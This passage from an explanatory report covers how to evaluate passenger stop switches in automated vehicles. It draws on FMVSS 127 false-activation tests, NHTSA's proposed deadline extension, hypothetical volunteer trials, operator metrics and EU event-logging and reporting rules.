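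Crash replays are biased because every one starts with a real danger, so they help to estimate B but provide little information about C or p. The evaluator also has to insert presses into ordinary trips on which nothing went wrong, in the same proportions as in service.

Simulated results are only as good as the simulation, so the European Commission requires manufacturers to compare their simulations with the real world, identify the inputs that affect the results most and allow a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty. For a stop switch, those inputs will probably include the passenger's delay and the gap to the vehicle behind. The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its forum adopted the new regulation on automated driving in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The parallel proposal for a global regulation combines simulation with track and road tests, according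 to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Testing for braking that nobody needs

A car that stops for everything would pass a test that only checks whether it stops, so the US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, tests for both failing to brake and braking unnecessarily. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian.

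In the tests for false activation, the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. It fails if the system adds 0.25 g (about 2.45 m/s²) or more of braking. These tests cover two well-known errors, but a car can pass both and still brake wrongly for something else. Lorry drivers have complained of braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle present. Some of those lorries stopped completely in the lane.

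New cars do not yet have to meet the standard. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and corrected it that November, including the test with a pedestrian hidden from view, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending that deadline to 1 September 2031, because the systems in 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

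The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes its proposed two-year extension, as Jacob (2026) explains in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. Some trade publications described the extension as already decided, including FenderBender in *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, although that article refers to a notice of proposed rulemaking. Carmakers have also challenged the standard in court. In spring 2026, National Law Review reported that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

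No. 127 does not cover passengers' requests to stop, but its method would suit them. An inspector could press the switch at several speeds and measure how soon the car slows, how hard it brakes and where it stops. To check that the car does not brake when nobody has asked it to, the inspector could drop a bag on the button, slam the door or, if the car accepts spoken commands, play a song containing the word "stop".

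The European Commission has introduced a similar test for self-parking cars. A person inside operates the driving controls while the car is parking itself, and the car must then continue according to the manufacturer's declared strategy. This checks that the car follows the strategy, but the strategy itself could still be poor.

A few tests also cannot show that an error is rare. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. After thirty trials without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 10%.

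### When do people press?

A trial with volunteers can measure how well passengers recognise danger. Researchers could drive the volunteers round a closed track in a car that seems driverless but has a hidden safety driver. Some volunteers would meet a danger that the car appears to have missed, such as a dummy in the road. Others would meet something alarming but harmless, such as a close pass by a lorry. The researchers would record who presses a control, which one they choose, and how long they take.

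Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers press the switch in the real danger and 5 of another 100 press it in the harmless event. Alarming but harmless events may be 200 times as common on real roads as dangers that the ADS has missed. There would then be 6 justified presses for every 100 unjustified ones, so p would be only about 6%, even though the volunteers distinguished the two events well. By the earlier illustrative figures, that is high enough to justify an in-lane stop on a quiet street but far too low to justify one on a motorway.

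The main uncertainty is the rate of needless presses, because only 5 out of 100 people pressed needlessly. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which puts p between about 3% and 13%. Neither end of that range changes the decision on either road. If it did, the researchers would need more volunteers.

Each volunteer should probably experience only one event, because after the first surprise they will watch the road more closely than an ordinary passenger. Some of them should be reading or chatting when it happens. Even then, volunteers who know they are in an experiment may press too late because they trust that they won't be harmed, or press early because they think the researchers want them to. A trial is therefore more useful for comparing two designs, such as a covered and an uncovered button, than for predicting how often people will press in service.

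Such trials could also show regulators how often passengers would misuse a brake pedal and whether a button would be better.

### What to count once the cars are in service

The most useful figures for p will come from the operators' own records. Each of the basic measures is easy to define too narrowly.

| Measure | What to count | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 trips | Every press, spoken request and call asking for a stop, separated by type of road | Passengers who do not know that the control exists |
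| Share justified | Requests where stopping reduced a real danger, or would have done | Reviewers who already know how the trip ended |
| Stopping place | Lane or kerb, time from request to standstill, time spent there | Pull-overs that end in a traffic lane |
| Collisions soon after | All collisions from the request until the vehicle has left the lane, including those between vehicles behind | Crashes that the operator never hears about |

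A request can be reasonable without being justified in the formula's sense, for example if the ADS was already braking fully. Reviewers should record the two judgements separately, because p depends only on whether the request was justified, while whether it was reasonable matters when a company decides whether to penalise somebody.

The operator must also follow up the stop requests that its vehicles did not carry out. If it examines only completed stops, it will find many that were unneeded but no cases where a passenger was right to ask and the vehicle kept going, so the evidence will always seem to favour a rule that allows fewer stops.

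Collisions will be too rare to show quickly whether a stopping rule prevents more harm than it causes. If 1,000 cars each make 20 trips a day, passengers request a stop on one trip in 1,000, and a tenth of those requests end in an in-lane stop, there will be 730 in-lane stops a year. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 leads to a collision, the operator would need 30,000 stops without a collision, which would take 41 years. Near misses are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. If the driver behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s² in 5% of stops, there will be about 36 such cases a year, which is enough to detect a large improvement.

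An operator could compare two versions of a stopping rule by assigning them to its cars at random. For example, some cars might search for a stopping place for at most five seconds and others for at most ten. Both groups would drive in similar weather and traffic, so differences in near misses would probably be due to the rule. The trial is fair to passengers only while nobody has good reason to think that one version is safer.

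European law requires the automated driving system to record some of the data needed. The system must record when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and when the vehicle reaches the minimal risk condition, each with the date, time, position and software version. It must also record the reason "as appropriate". An investigator can use the two positions and times to work out how far the vehicle travelled and how long it took to stop. The European Commission recommends storage for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. Its amendment of March 2026 left these recording rules unchanged.

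The recorded time only has to be accurate to within one second, and the ADS does not have to record a passenger's press separately. Even a complete record may therefore not show whether the passenger pressed the switch before or after the ADS began to brake. To evaluate its stopping rule, an operator needs to log the time of each press to within a tenth of a second, along with the distance and speed of the vehicle behind.

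Manufacturers must also report to the approval authority every year, with rates per hour or per kilometre. The Commission's list of reportable events includes user errors and misuse but has no separate entry for a passenger who was right to ask for a stop. If manufacturers follow the list literally, the authorities will receive a count of false alarms but not of justified requests. The Commission does not require the reports to be published, so a passenger or an independent researcher could not calculate p from them.
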